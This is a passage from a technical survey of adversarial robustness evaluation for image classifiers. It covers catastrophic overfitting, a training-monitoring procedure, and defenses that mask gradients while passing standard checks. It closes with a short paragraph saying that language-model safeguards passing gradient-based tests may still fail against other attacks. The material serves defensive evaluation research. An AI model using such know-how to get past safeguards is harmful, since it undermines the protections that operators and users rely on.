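| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Multi-step training can also suffer catastrophic overfitting. At a budget of 16/255, some of the five two-step PGD runs collapsed and others didn't, which produced a standard deviation of 14 points. Each step was 8/255, and plain FGSM collapses at that step size. Ten-step PGD used steps of 3.2/255 and didn't collapse at either budget. This suggests that step size matters more than the number of steps, but the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

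GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but accuracy under PGD was only 12.93%, close to guessing. At 16/255, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 28.88% to 20.56%, much more than the three-point drop at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion see no sign of masking in this, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop is normal without an AutoAttack result for ten-step PGD at 16/255.

*Make Some Noise* reports that N-FGSM also avoids the collapse at large budgets, provided the noise grows with ε, and that it matches or beats GradAlign. The 2026 comparisons by Pan and by Pan and Yao used only a budget of 8/255, so they don't show whether newer methods such as LIET still work at 16/255.

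A perturbation budget that avoids catastrophic overfitting on one dataset may cause it on another. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FGSM training with a random start fell to 0% accuracy at 8/255. GradAlign reached 42.08%, ten points below ten-step PGD. In a single ImageNet run at 6/255, FGSM reached 20.6% accuracy without the random start and 0.1% with it.

### A monitoring procedure

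The following checks suit a CIFAR-sized training run:

| What to compute | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of FGSM and PGD perturbations on one batch | Every 100 batches | It falls below two thirds of its usual value |
| Clean, FGSM and ten-step PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images | Every epoch | PGD accuracy is 8 points below its best, or FGSM or clean accuracy jumps |
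| AutoAttack accuracy of the chosen checkpoint | Once, after training | It is far below PGD accuracy |

The first check adds about 5% to the gradient computations in FGSM training, and the second about 10%. PGD's steps should be large enough to cross the whole allowed region. The checks should run in at least 32-bit arithmetic, because half precision can make a network look more robust than it is.

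The 8-point threshold comes from Pan's runs. In 600 healthy epochs, PGD accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its previous best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. In one run, the final AutoAttack accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 and 7.94% with a threshold of 10. A threshold of 5 worked as well as 8 in four runs, so acting too early does little harm. The cosine threshold is only a starting point that developers should adjust on a healthy run.

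Smaller samples need a wider margin. At 45% accuracy, the sampling error is about 1.6 points for 1,000 images but 4.4 points for a batch of 128, so a developer who checks only one new batch per epoch should wait for a drop of about 20 points. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable sign of catastrophic overfitting by itself, because Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

When a check fails, the developer should restore a checkpoint from before the drop. Keeping the last five epochs allows this even if the drop is detected late. The developer can use the running average of the weights instead, but only for a short time after the drop. With Pan's settings, 100 bad batches make up about 5% of the average, and a full bad epoch makes up 17%. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales activations using stored statistics, the developer must also recompute those statistics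 before evaluating the averaged weights. Without this step, Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance.

Restoring the weights without changing the training usually just delays the next collapse. With plain FGSM and no limit on resets, Pan's method reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. The developer should also reduce the step size, add noise or GradAlign, or use more PGD steps.

One of Pan's failed runs would not have triggered either of the PGD-based validation alarms. Its validation accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 59.2% and its cosine similarity was 0.85, but its test accuracy under 50 steps was only 25.6%. Pan thinks the network had memorized the validation data. That would be strange for images it never trained on, so it is worth checking whether the training and validation sets overlap. The run's clean test accuracy was 92.6%, about 13 points higher than in most healthy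 runs.

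## Defenses that pass the checks and still mask their gradients

Some published defenses have passed standard checks they should have failed, as Pan's failed run did. One showed none of the five warning signs, and another kept about 91% accuracy under attacks from the AutoAttack package.

### Noise that weakens every attack

Parametric noise injection (PNI), which Rakin, He and Fan proposed in 2019, adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations every time the network runs. Each value $v_i$ becomes

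$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in that layer. The network learns the noise levels $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training, with one level for each layer, channel or individual weight.

The designers reported that PNI showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers, including the one on PNI, that used the signs as a checklist for ruling out obfuscated gradients. To test this practice, they trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI, and attacked it with and without EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step. These are the accuracies at 4/255 with noise in the weights:

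| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | not needed | 50.94% | not needed |
| One noise level per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.36% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

The per-channel version appears to add more than 9 points of robustness under ordinary PGD. When the attack averages gradients (EOT), that version is 8 points less robust than the plain network. All ten ResNet versions that Popovic and colleagues tested, at two budgets, did worse than the plain network under PGD with EOT. On a vision transformer the drop was only one to two points, but in that test they added noise to fewer layers and averaged just five gradients.

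The table suggests that the warning signs missed this because most of them compare one attack with another, and the noise weakens both. Averaging lowers the per-channel network's accuracy by 12 points under FGSM and 18 under PGD, but PGD is the stronger attack with or without it. Noise also hinders black-box attacks, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size may succeed even with a poor gradient.

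Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper's claim that PNI passes all five tests and didn't repeat the tests on their own networks. Their results confirm only that the first sign is absent.

The noise may also have harmed training. The training attack probably followed a single noisy gradient, in which case the network learned from weaker adversarial examples. That would explain why PNI raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

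### A front end that hardly changes the image

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, masked gradients without any rounding, compression or deep loop. They put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier. The denoiser computes a correction and adds it to the image. They trained the denoiser on PGD examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of about one millionth, so it barely changes its input.

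The combined model therefore gives nearly the same labels as the classifier alone, including the wrong labels on adversarial examples. Its gradient can still be very different. A one-dimensional example is

$$f(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(5000x)$$

This function never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope is $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. An attacker who follows the slope often goes the wrong way, but can avoid this by treating $f(x)$ as $x$ when computing the gradient.

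Boytsov and colleagues don't establish that their denoiser works like this. They traced the gradients and found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the components were small. Counting zero gradients would therefore not have exposed the problem. The training objective is a plausible cause. With the classifier frozen and the denoiser almost fixed, misdirecting PGD may be the easiest way to lower the loss on PGD examples. This would be the same degenerate minimum as in single-step training.

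The front end alone doesn't stop the Square Attack. For that, they built a randomized ensemble, which picks one of three such models at random for each query. Results for ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 show what each part does:

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
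| Three networks at random | 2% | 76% | not applicable |
| Three at random, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD, and the random choice of network stalls the Square Attack.

The best-known result comes from an ensemble of classifiers first adversarially trained at 2/255. Its accuracy was 94.4% on clean images, 92.4% after AutoAttack's gradient attacks with EOT, and 90.8% after adding the Square Attack. When Boytsov and colleagues attacked the classifiers without their front ends and gave the resulting images to the full ensemble, accuracy fell to 18.2%. For comparison, they list 71.1% as the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, a leaderboard based on AutoAttack that doesn't accept randomized models.

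Boytsov and colleagues got the 90.8% by running AutoAttack with both gradient averaging and the Square Attack, and the attack still failed. AutoAttack's standard version includes the Square Attack but doesn't average gradients, while its version for randomized models averages gradients but leaves out the Square Attack. When the software detects randomness, it prints a warning that recommends the version for randomized models, so a user who follows the advice drops the attack that best exposes the masking in a single network.

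Randomness alone doesn't explain the failure. The same study included random ensembles of three different architectures, without front ends. In one, the members averaged 30% accuracy under PGD when attacked separately, and AutoAttack reduced the whole ensemble to 29%. Averaging gradients over the random choice of model works as an attack if each model's gradient is informative.

Unlike PNI, the front-end models showed warning signs. Their accuracy stayed above zero even at a perturbation budget of 1, and black-box attacks beat PGD on the single networks. Plotting accuracy against the budget would have given an evaluator good reason to distrust the AutoAttack figure.

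### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails on a defended model, the evaluator usually doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove this doubt by altering the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, the evaluator:

1. draws 999 random points from inside the allowed region and one from a corner, where every pixel moves by the full budget;
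2. runs these points and the original image through the defended network, stopping before the last layer;
3. trains a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner point and one for everything else, and skips the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly;
4. runs the defense's original attack on the new classifier.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should find it or another one nearby. The rest of the network stays the same, so anything in it that masks the gradient still does. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new logits to the range of the old ones, because very large logits can make an attack fail. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

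The test must be hard enough to expose a weak attack. It moves the decision boundary until it almost touches the planted point, then measures how often 400 random samples include an adversarial example. If random sampling often succeeds, so will a poor attack. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting and ease it until the attack almost always succeeds. An evaluator could therefore ease the test until a weak attack passes, so a reported score means little without the random success rate.

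They applied the test to 13 published defenses, all of which later attacks had broken or which they broke themselves. The original evaluations of 11 failed. Nobody had previously broken two of those 11:

- Sarkar and colleagues' training method had a reported accuracy of 60.15%. Its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because the code kept updating the network's normalization statistics during the attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defense's real accuracy to 1% or less.
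- Yang and colleagues' detector had a reported accuracy of 99%. For detectors, the test has one version in which the attack must avoid detection and another in which it must trigger it, so that an attack can't pass both by ignoring the detector. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The altered classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, so the two labels always agree and the flaw has no effect in the test. The other evaluation was of Feature Scattering, one of the defenses that Ma and colleagues had tested. The test was too easy in this case because random sampling found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time.

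Conversely, four attacks that had already broken a defense failed the test, including two from AutoAttack. Their successes still count, but a better attack might lower accuracy further. Because all 13 defenses turned out to be weak, the study doesn't show how the test performs on a robust one.

The test needs changes if the last layer isn't linear. It should work well on the front-end networks, because the denoiser stays in place when the last layer is replaced.

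### Adaptive Gradient Shielding

Qassim, Reginal and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient Shielding for Consistent Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning*, propose a defense that smooths sensitive features while a small controller "selectively regulates gradient flow". Their abstract criticizes many earlier defenses for gradient masking. It reports these gains:

| Dataset and attack | Without the defense | With it |
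|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 61.5% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| ImageNet subset, 20-step PGD | 18.6% | 39.3% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.4 points, and the controller increased computation by 3.2%. The abstract names one other attack, the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. All three attacks follow the defended model's gradient, which the defense is designed to regulate.

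PGD does more damage than FGSM, as it should, but the same was true of PNI. The abstract includes no black-box, transfer or adaptive attack, and no perturbation budget. Its figures could reflect either real robustness or masking. A transfer attack from the same network without the controller would help tell them apart, as would BPDA with the gradient regulation left out of the backward pass.

### Training a classifier by reinforcement learning

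*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports far more checks. It trains an image classifier by trial and error. The network picks a class at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward if it is right. Half the time, it picks from all the classes uniformly at random instead.

With ten classes, the average training gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the chance of picking the correct class:

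$$w = 0.5\,p_y + 0.05$$

An image that the network classifies confidently and correctly therefore counts up to 11 times as much as one it gets badly wrong. Zou and colleagues attribute the method's effect on gradients to the randomness of training, but this change in weighting could also contribute.

They tested the method alone and combined with adversarial training on FGSM examples. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies for a six-layer network:

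| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget of 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, same budget | not applicable | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| PGD, L-infinity, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, L-infinity, 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| AutoAttack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

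The headline result is the rise from 5% to 56% in the first row. The fourth row shows how little it says about robustness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 16/255 gives an L2 change of at most

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{16}{255} \approx 3.5$$

which is well within the L2 budget of 7.0. True accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 4.18% with reinforcement learning alone and 8.49% with both methods. L2 PGD missed adversarial examples for about half the images in the first case and 40% in the second. Clean accuracies differ slightly between the paper's tables, so the tests may have used different copies of the networks, but that could hardly explain such large gaps.

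Zou and colleagues accept much of this. They write that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, and cite the transfer and AutoAttack results as evidence. They measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive PGD steps, which was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. A negative value can mean the gradient is unstable, but it can also mean each step of 0.3 overshoots and the next one comes back. Smaller steps would help distinguish the two.

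Their main claim is that the combination is more robust than adversarial training alone. The AutoAttack results support it, with 32.41% accuracy for the combination and 19.55% for adversarial training alone. The paper gives the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without clearly stating the norm. An L-infinity limit of 7/255 fits best, since an L2 budget of 7.0 should have left the ordinary network with almost no accuracy.

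The paper treats the last AutoAttack figure as the Square Attack's own result. It is more likely the accuracy left after all the attacks, because two of the earlier columns are identical. If so, the Square Attack succeeded against the combined model on about 8% of the images where the gradient attacks had failed. The share was about 10% with adversarial training alone, so the 8% is not strong evidence of extra masking at this budget.

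The advantage nearly disappears on harder datasets. Under AutoAttack, the combination scored 15.14% against 13.95% on CIFAR-100 and 8.94% against 8.08% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, while its clean accuracy was lower by 7 and 12 points, respectively. Zou and colleagues name the lack of an attack designed for their method as a limitation, so it is unclear how much of the CIFAR-10 advantage would remain under such an attack.

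### Language-model safeguards

Huang and colleagues' warning about quantized networks applies directly to language models, but it isn't a measurement of masking. Text also consists of separate tokens, so a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one with another. A safeguard that withstands a gradient-based test may therefore fail against other attacks.
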